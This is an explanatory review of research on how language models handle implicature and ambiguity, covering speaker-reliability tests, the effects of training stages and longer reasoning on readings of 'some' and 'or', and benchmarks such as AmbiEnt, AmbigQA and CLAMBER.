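How much a listener should infer also depends on who is speaking. A colleague may leave out a detail because it is obvious or because he forgot it. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called Build What I Mean, in which a model places coloured blocks on a grid. An instruction might ask for three green blocks and then a stack of two blocks beside them, without giving the stack's colour. The natural inference is that the stack is green too.

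Pragmatic Pia leaves out a colour or number only when this inference is correct. Literal Lisa leaves out just as much, and everything she does say is reliable, but the inference is correct for only four of her 12 incomplete instructions. The model is given the intended structure after each attempt, so it can learn that the inference often fails for Lisa. Here, experience with the speaker cancels the inference, whereas a later remark did so in ImplicatureX.

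GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 built more than 95% of the fully specified structures correctly. When Pia's instructions were incomplete, they drew the natural inference unprompted 89% to 98% of the time. In the first experiment, the models rated their certainty from 1 to 4 after each structure. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1 was 0.6 points less certain with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini 0.28 and Claude 0.1. The speaker made no difference on complete instructions, so the models that lost confidence did so only when they had to infer something. People adjusted their ratings more than any of the models did.

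In the second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction. They earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. Asking and then building correctly yields 5 points. Relying on an inference that is right with probability p yields an average of 20p − 10 points, which exceeds 5 only if p is above 0.75. The inference is always right for Pia, so a model should stop asking once it has learned to trust her. For Lisa, it is right a third of the time and loses 3.3 points on average, so a model should ask about every gap in her instructions.

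| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy once the speakers are known | 0 | 12 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to the best policy. Gemini asked about nearly every gap and lost about 59 points by asking Pia unnecessary questions. GPT-5.1 asked Lisa nothing, although perfect use of questions would have earned 100 more points on her incomplete instructions than always making the natural inference. Claude asked Lisa one more question than Pia, but the difference means little because the totals imply only four sessions per model.

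GPT-5.1 showed the most striking contrast, as its ratings tracked the speaker best but it asked almost no questions. Bila and colleagues conclude that models can notice that a speaker is unreliable without acting on it. However, the ratings and questions came from separate sessions, and being asked for a rating each time may have made the models pay more attention to their mistakes. The models also wrongly explained that Lisa left out more than Pia, when the speakers actually differed in whether the gaps could be filled from context.

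The human comparison is less direct for questions than for ratings. In the original experiment, people could type a question but got no reply, and half of them never asked one. The rest asked questions in response to 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's, so they also adjusted to the speaker, though far less sharply than the best policy in the models' game would require.

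## The effects of training, model size and longer reasoning

The models in these experiments often differ in training, size and length of reasoning all at once, so their scores alone can't show which difference matters. Ruis and colleagues made an early attempt to find out in a study from 2022 and 2023. Developers have since replaced the models they tested, but later researchers still build on the study and dispute its main conclusion, that a model's skill with implicature depends largely on how its developer tuned it.

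### An early comparison of tuning methods

The table shows the models' average accuracy on the 600 yes/no exchanges from Ruis and colleagues across the six prompt wordings. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

| Kind of model | Models | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | GPT-3, OPT, BLOOM and others | 51–61% | 53–69% |
| Tuned on dialogue | BlenderBot | 53% | 53% |
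| Tuned with one instruction per benchmark | T0, Flan-T5 | 56–61% | 47–62% |
| Tuned with one instruction per example | ChatGPT, Cohere-command and others | 60–72% | 74–80% |
| The same | GPT-4 | 82% | 82% |

The last three rows differ in how developers wrote the training instructions. For T0 and Flan-T5, they used one instruction, such as "Say whether the second sentence follows from the first", for every item in a dataset. For the models in the last two rows, each training example had its own instruction, so the training covered a much wider range of requests. Ruis and colleagues concluded that this variety was important for understanding implicature.

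They couldn't test that directly because OpenAI hadn't published how it trained its models, which may also have differed from the others in size, data and preference tuning. The closest thing to a controlled comparison was between Cohere-command and the 52-billion-parameter base model that Cohere had tuned to make it. Without worked examples, the tuned model scored 60.2% and the base model 58.5%, a smaller gap than the variation between prompt wordings. With five examples, the scores were 75.4% and 65.1%.

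The worked examples seem to have taught Cohere-command, the tuned model, little about implicature. It still scored 73.5% when Ruis and colleagues replaced the answers in the examples with random ones, so the examples had helped mainly by showing the format. GPT-3, a base model, scored 57.7% without examples, 64.7% with five randomly labelled ones and 68.7% with five correctly labelled ones, so more than half of its gain didn't depend on correct answers. The base models' low scores in the third column are partly due to the unfamiliar task.

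GPT-4 did much better on generalised implicatures, which depend less on context, than on particularised ones. It scored 89.9% on 47 generalised implicatures and 71.6% on 94 particularised ones, while people scored 92.2% and 83.2%.

Worked reasoning narrowed that gap. Ruis and colleagues gave GPT-4 five examples that spelled out the steps to the answer, and its overall score rose to 86.5%, level with the average person. On particularised implicatures it scored 81.6%, compared with 72.0% with thirty ordinary examples. In one test item, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is a bus. GPT-4 misread this reply under all six prompt wordings with ordinary examples, but got it right under five of them with worked reasoning.

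The worked examples made GPT-4 write at length and presumably also gave it some of Grice's theory. Several of its published answers contain the same sentence about the speaker being a cooperative conversational partner, probably copied from the examples. The method lowered the scores of some other models. GPT-3's score fell from 68.7% to 60.3%, and that of text-davinci-001, an early tuned model from OpenAI, fell from 74.5% to 67.3%.

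### What each stage of training changes

Open models allow a better comparison, because some developers release a copy of the model after each stage of training. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 such copies. These included three copies of each of six models: the base model, one after instruction tuning and one after preference tuning. The other four were Qwen3 base models.

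They also replaced yes/no answers with explanations. In one item, someone asks a colleague leaving work on a Friday, "Are you going to the gym?" He could reply that he has been slacking off and needs to catch up, or he could say, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes, but the first is candid and the second is playful. The model has to explain what he intends with a given reply and why he might prefer it to the other. GPT-4o wrote 1,298 such items with reference explanations, and three of the researchers kept the 650 that all three approved.

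GPT-4.1 then graded the models' explanations on a ten-point scale. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and preference-tuned models generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons, the instruction-tuned version beat the base version 61% to 74% of the time for five of the six models. For the sixth, the largest OLMo-2 model (32 billion parameters), the base version won 57% of the time. Preference-tuned versions beat instruction-tuned ones in every family, 55% to 92% of the time.

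These win rates may partly reflect better writing. Preference tuning trains a model to produce replies that raters like, and the grader may have favoured them for the same reasons. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 which pragmatic skill each winning explanation showed, but the three options didn't include clarity or organisation. Two human annotators mostly agreed with GPT-4.1's verdicts (Cohen's kappa was 0.56 to 0.73), though people can also favour a well-written answer.

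A yes/no test avoids this problem, and Kou and colleagues ran one on several models of the same kind. They used 95 of the exchanges from Ruis and colleagues, included the same four worked examples in every prompt, and allowed no thinking. They also measured how often each copy gave the pragmatic answer on the IMPPRES pairs for "some".

| | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
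|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect answers, OLMo-2 7B | 69.8% | 73.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Indirect answers, OLMo-3 7B | 67.0% | 76.8% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Indirect answers, Tülu-3 8B | – | 76.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| "Some", OLMo-2 7B | 43.6% | 42.3% | 37.2% | 24.4% |
| "Some", OLMo-3 7B | 75.6% | 39.7% | 53.8% | 32.1% |
| "Some", Tülu-3 8B | – | 46.2% | 14.1% | 14.1% |

(Reinforcement learning here means training that rewards answers a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. OLMo-3's instruction tuning used examples with written-out reasoning.)

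Instruction tuning improved OLMo-3's score on indirect answers by about ten points. OLMo-2 gained 3.5 points, which could easily be chance with only 95 items. Preference tuning added nothing in any model family. But Yu and colleagues found that the preference-tuned OLMo-2 7B beat its base model 89% of the time at explaining what a speaker meant. General preference tuning therefore seems to help a model explain an implied meaning much more than it helps the model choose one. Tuning on pragmatic examples may work differently. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* reports in its review of earlier work that preference tuning on such examples is more effective than supervised tuning.

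Yu and colleagues also found higher scores for base models than earlier studies had. On the original test, without worked examples, OLMo-2 base models scored 70.5% to 75.5%, matching the tuned models of 2022. Tuning still helps, but a model can learn a good deal about indirect answers just from predicting text.

Tuning made all three models interpret "some" more literally. Most of the change came with instruction tuning in OLMo-3, preference tuning in Tülu-3 and reinforcement learning in OLMo-2. These results only partly support Kou and colleagues' prediction that reinforcement learning would be responsible. Tülu-3 had already turned literal before that stage, and applying reinforcement learning on mathematics directly to OLMo-3's base model left its rate of non-literal readings at 78.2%. In OLMo-3's full training, however, reinforcement learning lowered that rate from 53.8% to 32.1%, so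 it may contribute to the change in some training recipes.

Training on written-out reasoning doesn't always have this effect either. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of its larger R1 model, gave the pragmatic answer for "some" 85.9% of the time, compared with 41.0% for the base model.

These figures are uncertain because they rest on only 26 to 33 items per word. Some of them could also come from a change in how readily a model answers "yes" in general. OLMo-3's instruction tuning cut its pragmatic answers for adjective pairs such as "good" and "excellent" from 39.5% to 5.3%, about as large a fall as for "some". R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's rates rose for all of these words together. The comparison shows when the answers changed, but it can't identify what in the training data changed them.

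Models also read "if" literally. "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" normally suggests that you won't get the money otherwise, but by the logical definition it is true whenever the lawn stays unmown. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept closely to the logical definition and failed in cases where people rely on context. One of the twelve, GPT-4o, doesn't generate reasoning before it answers, so long reasoning can't be the only source of literal readings.

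### Changing only the amount of thinking

Research on people suggests that more thinking could make implicatures either more or less common. On one theory, a listener has to work to get from "some" to "not all", so more thinking should produce more implicatures. Adults who reject "Some elephants are mammals" take longer to answer than those who accept it, and adults reject it less often under time pressure, although other experiments have produced conflicting results. On the other theory, listeners draw the implicature automatically and cancel it if the context or a check of the literal meaning counts against it. A model that used its thinking for such checks would interpret sentences more literally.

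Kou and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by changing only how much each model thought, while its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stayed fixed. Some models have a switch that turns thinking on or off, and others have settings for low and high effort. For models that always think, the researchers inserted an empty block of thinking so that the model answered immediately. The table shows the change in percentage points from the least to the most thinking. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

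| | "Some": pragmatic answers | "Or": pragmatic answers | Indirect answers: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2* | −36.4* | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3* | −46.5* | +2.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0* | −57.6* | +26.0* |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8* | −24.7* | +3.2 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6* | −18.8* | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.5 | −20.0* | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9* | +1.9 | +10.0* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2* | +10.6 | +2.5 |

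Of the 40 open models, 30 became significantly more literal about "some", "or" or both. Chance alone would produce only about two such models, given two tests per model and a 2.5% chance per test of a false result in that direction. Four models became less literal, one became more literal only in the yes/no format, and five didn't change significantly. On larger sets of 300 items per word, 47 of 48 shifts remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

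The 40 models aren't 40 independent cases, though. At least 18 are Qwen models or models that other developers built from them.

### Where in its thinking a model changes its answer

To find out when the reading changes, Kou and colleagues let a model finish thinking and saved the trace. They then cut the trace after its first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), after 128, and so on up to 2,048. At each cut, they ended the thinking and made the model answer from what remained.

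With an empty reasoning trace, Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer for "some" on 35.8% of items. This rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens of reasoning and fell to 1.1% after the complete trace. "Or" showed the same pattern, which Kou and colleagues call "entertain, then cancel" because the model seems to accept "not all" early in its reasoning and reject it later. In one published trace about "Some elephants are mammals", the model writes that the sentence is technically correct but may not be very precise. It then treats the task as judging only whether the description is good, not whether it is the best.

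The later fall is common, but few models show the early rise. Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-reasoning showed no rise, and Phi-4-reasoning fell from 61.5% to 9.0%. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the newest models in the study, dropped from 38.4% to 0% on "or" but only from 28.2% to 16.7% on "some". Qwen3.5-9B rose from 35.9% to 57.1% and then fell to zero, but about two thirds of its traces were discarded because some cuts gave no valid answer.

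Kou and colleagues also report that 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's individual traces for "some" gave a pragmatic answer at an early cut and a literal one at the end. This is weaker evidence than the averages, because a trace needed only one pragmatic answer across up to eight cuts to count as starting pragmatic. With eight cuts and an independent 15% chance of a stray pragmatic answer at each, 73% of traces would contain at least one.

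Cutting the trace also changes what the model does, so an answer at 128 tokens isn't a record of what it "believed" at that point. The wording of the trace adds little evidence. Phrases such as "technically" came before the change in only 20.6% of the traces where the answer changed, and they also appeared in 39.1% of the traces where it didn't.

The content of a model's thinking matters as well as its length. When Kou and colleagues started Qwen3.5-9B's thinking with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, the model gave the pragmatic answer for "some" 44.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% with ordinary thinking and 39.7% with no thinking. Opening sentences about careful reasoning and strict logic gave rates of 11.5% and 5.1% respectively. In Qwen3-8B, the sentence about intentions raised the rate from 0% to only 12.8%, hardly more than the 9.0% with the sentence about logic.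 All three sentences also lowered that model's accuracy on indirect answers by about five points.

Training can change the content of the thinking too. In *PragReST* (2026), Park, Huang and colleagues had models generate their own problems and trained them to reason counterfactually, about how things would have been under other conditions. *Understand the Implication* (2025) describes a similar approach, which adds written reasoning to supervised and preference tuning on indirect answers. When Kou and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter *PragReST* model with its thinking on, it gave the pragmatic answer for "some" 19.2% of the time, compared with 0% for Qwen3-8B. The two models were about equally accurate on indirect answers.

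A simpler remedy is to use the answer the model gives early in its thinking and ignore the rest. Kou and colleagues did this after 128 tokens for questions about what the speaker of a "some" or "or" sentence believes. Qwen3-8B's pragmatic answers rose from 1.2% to 20.5%, which recovered only some of those lost through thinking. The method also requires knowing in advance which questions call for it.

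### Changes of reading and changes of answer

A model that gives fewer pragmatic answers may have become more literal or more likely to answer "no". To distinguish between these, Kou and colleagues asked whether the speaker's statement left the second statement open, which made "no" the pragmatic answer.

With this question, Qwen3-8B's result changed direction, and thinking raised its pragmatic answers by 22.7 points from almost zero. Averaged over the two questions, its pragmatic answers fell from about 19% without thinking to 12% with it. That is a fall of about 7 points, compared with 38 on the original question alone. The trace results for Qwen3-8B come from the original question, so part of the fall to 1.1% is probably a shift towards answering "no".

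Some of the shift toward literal answers is still real. In a three-way choice without "yes" or "no", thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's pragmatic answers for "some" by 34.0 points, although that question asks what must be true and so invites a logical answer. Thinking also lowered pragmatic answers in models that passed the check with the reversed question, by 31.7 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 11.7 points for gpt-oss-20b. Of the 24 models that took the three-way test on the larger sets, 21 became more literal about at least one of the two words with thinking.

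The same checks explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to be an exception. The table shows changes in percentage points for "some", "or" and words such as "may" combined, and an asterisk again marks a significant change.

| | Original question ("yes" is pragmatic) | Reversed question ("no" is pragmatic) | Three-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −15.2* | −3.4 | −8.8* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +19.2* | −13.0* | −9.7* |
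| Claude Opus 4.8 | +10.8* | +5.0* | −1.3 |

After thinking, Sonnet answered "yes" more often to both questions, and its pragmatic readings rose by only about 3 points on average across the two. Its apparent gain is therefore mostly a greater tendency to say "yes", and it became more literal on the three-way choice. The evidence that thinking made Opus read these words more pragmatically is stronger, because its rate rose on both questions. GPT-5 became more literal on both questions and the three-way choice, but by less than the original question alone suggests.

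DeepSeek-V4 was tested only on the original question. Thinking raised its pragmatic answers for "some" by 8.9 points in the Pro version and 16.9 in the smaller Flash version, but a growing preference for "yes" could explain the increase. Magistral-Small, an open model, showed such a preference, as its rate of pragmatic answers rose on the original question and fell by 52.9 points on the reversed one. The claim that thinking makes models read "some" and "or" literally is therefore well supported for open models of moderate size, but the evidence is mixed for the strongest models in the study.

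### Whether the literal reading is a mistake

Kou and colleagues accept that both readings of "some" are permitted. They describe the shift as a change of interpretation and point out that a test with one correct answer can't distinguish such a change from a loss of ability.

Some of the literal answers are clearly better than the pragmatic ones. In one published trace, the model does not conclude that a speaker who says "all" believes "some" to be false, which counts as a literal answer. Thinking can also strengthen an ordinary inference while lowering the average. In Qwen3.8-27B, the rate of inferences from a negated sentence to a positive one, such as from "not all" to "some", rose by 56.2 points, although the model's overall rate for "some" fell.

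The odd pairs can't explain Qwen3-8B's final rate of 1.1% on the original question. If the six types of pair are equally common, the model drew the plain inference from "some" to "not all" at most 7% of the time. People usually draw this inference, so a model that hardly ever does will often misjudge what a speaker meant, even though it isn't making a logical error.

The clearest evidence that longer reasoning can make a model worse comes from scenarios that state what the speaker has checked, because that information determines which reading is appropriate. At low effort, gpt-oss-120b was the only model that clearly used this information, and at high effort it became less responsive to it. The difference between its answers in the two kinds of scenario, which vary in what the speaker has checked, fell from 84.0 percentage points at low effort to 62.5 at high effort.

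Whether the literal or the pragmatic reading is safer depends on the request. If a user writes "Some of the backups are corrupt", an assistant that takes this to mean the rest are fine may restore from a bad one, so the literal reading is safer. For "Delete some of the old logs", the pragmatic reading is safer, because the literal one would allow the assistant to delete them all.

### Which inferences benefit from thinking and size

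When a reply makes sense only in context, thinking usually helps or makes no clear difference. Kou and colleagues ran 14 models on another test of indirect answers. In one exchange, someone considering a new job is asked "Do you want a new challenge?" and replies that they have been bored at work. Thinking significantly improved ten of the models and made none significantly worse. Qwen3-8B gained 17.5 points on this test and 10.7 on metaphors. It also got better at recognising presuppositions, such as the assumption in "Her brother called" that she has a brother.

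Part of the gain probably arises because some models do poorly without thinking. Skywork-OR1-7B improved most, by 32.8 points, but with thinking turned off it had to answer after an empty thinking block, which its training hadn't prepared it for. Qwen3-32B, which has a built-in switch for thinking, gained 3.1 points, which was not a significant change. Of the closed or remotely served models, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved significantly on the exchanges from Ruis and colleagues. On the telephone implicatures collected by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, thinking made little difference to Qwen3-8B, which recognised 36.0% without it and 38.7% with it.

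Thinking also raised the rate of pragmatic answers for pairs of adjectives, by 41.7 points in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 58.3 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. People draw the implicature more often for some pairs than for others (scalar diversity), so such a rise could bring a model closer to people on some pairs and further from them on others. Kou and colleagues planned to compare the models' rates with people's for each pair but didn't run that test.

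Size helps most clearly with explaining what a speaker meant. Yu and colleagues compared two Llama models trained on the same text, and the 70-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter one 66% of the time. The amount of training text may matter as much. Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter base model, trained on about nine times as much text as OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter base model, averaged 6.48 on the study's ten-point scale, compared with 6.13 for OLMo-2. However, the two families also differ in other ways.

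The evidence for indirect answers is less regular. In the study by Ruis and colleagues, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 72.3% across four OpenAI models of increasing size, but no other family improved significantly with size unless the models had worked examples. Cohere-command even did better with 6 billion parameters (66.3%) than with 52 billion (60.2%). The researchers extended the trend between two sizes of GPT-3 and estimated that the model would need 642 billion parameters to match people. Newer small models can do far better than that trend suggests. Qwen3-8B scored 79.7% on the test without thinking or worked examples, close to GPT-4's 81.8%, though the test's exchanges have been public since 2020 and may have been in its training data.

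A model's size doesn't predict how thinking affects its interpretation of "some". The larger of the two gpt-oss models dropped by 6.4 points and the smaller by 30.8. Of two OLMo-3 models with the same training recipe, only the larger became significantly more literal. Among the study's Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, the largest had the biggest drop, but its training differed from that of the smaller ones, which learned from the outputs of larger models.

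## Detecting that a sentence or request has several readings

To draw an implicature, a model has to settle on one reading. When a sentence is ambiguous, it first has to detect that there are several. For example, "John and Anna are married" may mean that they are married to each other or to other people.

### What a detection test asks for

A detection test gives the model a sentence or a request, sometimes with context. The simplest tests ask the model to label it as ambiguous or not. Others ask for a list of the readings, or for a rewrite that expresses each one. For "John and Anna are married", the rewrites could be "John and Anna are married to each other" and "John and Anna are both married". Rewrites show whether the model has found the real source of the ambiguity. Labels are easy to score, but a model can get them right without finding it.

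A test also needs unambiguous items as controls. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) put three ambiguities in every business task and told the models to name exactly three types of ambiguity. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's choices were right 92% of the time and GPT-5.1's 88%. Because the models couldn't answer that a text was clear, these figures don't show how often they would report ambiguities that aren't there in ordinary business writing.

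Even with controls, plain accuracy can mislead. If 35% of the items are ambiguous, a model that labels every item clear scores 65%. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy on ambiguous items and the accuracy on clear ones, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% regardless of how many items are ambiguous.

### AmbiEnt

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, an entailment test with 1,645 English sentence pairs. A pair counts as ambiguous if different readings lead to different labels (follows, contradicts or neither). For example, "John and Anna are not a couple" contradicts "John and Anna are married" if the second sentence means they are married to each other, but not if it means each is married to someone else.

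With this definition, researchers don't have to list every reading of a sentence, which can be impractical. But it makes ambiguity depend on the second sentence. If the second sentence were "Anna has a spouse", it would follow on both readings, so the pair would count as clear.

Liu and colleagues wrote or collected 142 of the pairs. For the rest, an OpenAI model generated candidates similar to pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Linguistics students then labelled these candidates and reworded them to express each reading, and the researchers checked the results. About 35% of the final pairs are ambiguous. In a sample of these, the ambiguity was most often pragmatic (45%), as in "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car", which can express a worry or break bad news. In another 20%, it was lexical.

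People could see the readings once they were pointed out. When nine crowdworkers each gave an ambiguous pair a single label, they hardly agreed (a kappa of 0.12). When they labelled the rewritten versions, kappa rose to 0.67. The workers accepted the real readings as possible 96.7% of the time, though they also accepted 46.7% of the distractors, which were close paraphrases made by machine translation. For 89.7% of the pairs, the majority accepted every real reading and agreed with the dataset's label for each. Liu and colleagues round this figure to 90% and compare the models' scores with it.

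Language models took three tests that used only the ambiguous pairs. In one, the prompt explained that an ambiguity made it impossible to judge a claim, gave four worked examples, and asked the model to write out each reading and its label. Crowdworkers checked 50 answers from each model. An answer was correct only if most of them accepted every reading and chose the same labels as the model. GPT-4 scored 32%, ChatGPT 18% and LLaMA 65B 10%. With 50 items, GPT-4's score has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap to 90%.

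Some of ChatGPT's correct answers were also less insightful than they looked, because they separated the readings without explaining where the ambiguity lay. "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams" can mean that she advises him to follow his dreams, or that he ignores her advice in order to follow them. ChatGPT repeated the sentence and added "and therefore does follow his dreams" for one reading and "does not" for the other.

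Another test showed GPT-4 an ambiguous sentence and one of its readings, and asked it to judge four statements true or false: the sentence may mean this, does not necessarily mean this, cannot mean this, and can only mean this. The first two are true and the others false. GPT-4 got 63.0% right, where guessing would score 50%. It judged all four correctly for only 2.5% of the readings, below the 6.25% expected from guessing. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it agreed that the sentence could mean either one, but also that it could *only* mean the first and could *only* mean the second. This contradiction may partly reflect a bias toward answering "True."

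For the remaining test, Liu and colleagues had a model continue each rewrite 100 times, without asking it any questions, and measured how much less probable those continuations were after the original sentence. If a continuation had a probability of 0.02 after "John and Anna are married to each other" and 0.01 after "John and Anna are married", the difference in log probability would be log 2, or about 0.69. The average difference measures how poorly the original sentence predicts what would follow that reading. The researchers did the same for a distractor, made by replacing one noun in the original, such as "school" with "library". A model passed if the average was smaller for every real reading than for the distractor.

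FLAN-T5 passed on 81% of items, although none of the readings it wrote had been correct. GPT-3 passed on 76% and LLaMA on 69%. Guessing would give 33%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 couldn't be tested because OpenAI didn't release the necessary probabilities. The test may be fairly easy, since replacing a school with a library changes the topic, and a model could detect that without representing two readings.

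None of these tests measured false alarms. Liu and colleagues did include unambiguous pairs when they tested smaller models trained for entailment, which had to predict the full set of possible labels. The best one got the exact set for 43.6% of pairs, compared with 14.3% for guessing. They also used a similar model to look for ambiguity in 200 political claims. It flagged 89% of the claims that fact-checkers had described as ambiguous, but these made up only 12% of the claims it flagged. Some of the other flagged claims were ambiguous too, such as the claim that Rhode Island was "almost dead last" in how long murderers must serve before parole, which could mean the shortest time or the longest.

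### Later tests of the same skill

No one seems to have repeated the full set of AmbiEnt tests on a current model, though two studies from 2025 repeated part of the set. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) used AmbiEnt's sentences to study models' activations, but didn't report new scores on the original tests.

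In *Correct-Detect*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 62 ambiguous entailment pairs and their clear counterparts. One prompt told the models to answer "Ambiguous" if they found the question ambiguous, but neither did so on any of the ambiguous pairs. When a different prompt told them to stop and consider whether there was enough context, GPT-4o detected 21% of the ambiguities and Llama 2%. The entailment format may partly explain these low rates, because it includes a "neither" label that a model can use for unclear cases.

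GPT-4o had the opposite problem with pronouns. In "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him", "him" could be either man. In "Matthew told Joshua that he rewarded the client", "he" is more likely to be Matthew. Shore and colleagues tested about 970 sentences of each kind:

| | Ambiguous sentences detected | Clear sentences answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, question only | 23% | 88% |
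| GPT-4o, allowed to answer "Ambiguous" | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, asked whether "the ambiguity here" can be resolved | over 99% | 5% |
| OpenAI o3, allowed to answer "Ambiguous" | 73% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, allowed to answer "Ambiguous" | 6% | 86% |

The prompts that made GPT-4o detect more ambiguities also made it report ambiguity in sentences where most people saw none. When the prompt presupposed an ambiguity, the model hardly distinguished these sentences from ambiguous ones.

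The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because people could answer "Probably Matthew", which counted as detecting the ambiguity in an ambiguous sentence and as a correct answer in a clear one. Someone who hedged every answer could therefore score well on both kinds of sentence. Given the same options, GPT-4o answered 80% of the clear sentences correctly.

*Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models with about 7 billion parameters could tell if a sentence was ambiguous. On the AmbiEnt dataset, Mistral scored 70%, Qwen-2.5 69%, Llama-3 64% and Gemma 30%. If the test had the same proportion of ambiguous sentences as the full dataset, always answering "no" would have scored about 65%. Gemma's low score fits its tendency to answer "yes" to nearly everything.

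The researchers also made small changes to ambiguous sentences. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" remains ambiguous if "telescope" becomes "binoculars", but not if it becomes "book", because nobody sees with a book. The models scored only 36% to 53% on these sentences, even though probes of two of the models told a sample of them apart much better.

Reasoning seems to reduce this kind of bias. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many models strongly favoured one answer, such as "Yes", when they did not reason. When they reasoned step by step, their answers became more balanced in most cases. On the yes/no task, most models improved on a measure that weights both classes equally, but their plain accuracy fell. The tests remained difficult even with reasoning.

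### AmbigQA and CLAMBER

AmbigQA, published in 2020 by Sewon Min and colleagues, consists of factual questions from an earlier dataset, Natural Questions. A question counts as ambiguous if it has several plausible answers, and annotators wrote a more specific question for each one. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Many of the questions are really underspecified. For example, "Who was the president?" has a clear enough meaning but needs a year.

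*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) examines whether models ask about the ambiguities they recognise. As part of the study, ten models classified 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The table gives results for four of the models, with balanced accuracies calculated from the other two columns.

| | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
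| GPT-4 | 94% | 15% | 55% |
| GPT-4, with Wikipedia passages | 91% | 27% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 80% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 76% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 55% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Wikipedia passages | 70% | 64% | 67% |

GPT-4 recognised over 90% of the clear questions, but mainly because it called most questions clear, including most of the ambiguous ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on clear and ambiguous questions, was about 55% without passages ((94.1 + 15.0) / 2) and 59% with them ((91.1 + 26.8) / 2). Always giving the same answer would score 50%. If nine in ten questions in a test were clear, GPT-4 without passages would have a plain accuracy of 86% despite missing 85% of the ambiguous questions.

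GPT-4o had the opposite bias. It detected 80% of the ambiguous questions but also labeled 62% of the clear ones ambiguous. It labeled 65% of the rewritten questions ambiguous too, although the annotators had meant them to have only one reading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with passages had the best balanced accuracy of the ten models, at only 67%.

Some of the models' errors may be errors in the dataset. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) found questions marked as ambiguous that have only one answer as worded. One asks for the latest version of the iPhone's software, and the annotators had added rewrites asking for the latest version in 2017, 2016 and 2014. Another asks when and where the Winter Olympics began, which the annotators had split into two questions. A model that called either question clear would be marked wrong. Tang and colleagues corrected and completed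 the answers for 96 AmbigQA questions and added four questions of their own to make a cleaner set of 100.

More recent work gives little reason to think that small models can reliably detect ambiguity. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (October 2026) scored detectors by the chance that they rank a random ambiguous question above a random clear one, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a question ambiguous. When prompted directly, one model averaged 0.49 across four datasets, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

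Most AmbigQA results for stronger models measure how they respond to ambiguous questions rather than whether they detect the ambiguity. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (November 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 without hinting that the questions were ambiguous. Like the open models in the study, they tended to answer immediately and often assumed the wrong reading. These results don't show whether they would have identified the ambiguity if asked.

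CLAMBER, a 2024 benchmark by Tong Zhang and colleagues, covers ambiguous requests for information more broadly. In one example, about a present for someone's mother, the helper would need to know her interests and the budget. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) reproduces CLAMBER's prompt, which tells the model either to answer or to ask a clarifying question. Asking counts as detecting an ambiguity, so a model that detects one but judges a guess more helpful is scored as having missed it. According to Shore and colleagues, models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama did only slightly better than chance, and step-by-step reasoning helped marginally. There don't seem to be published CLAMBER results for the strongest 2026 models.

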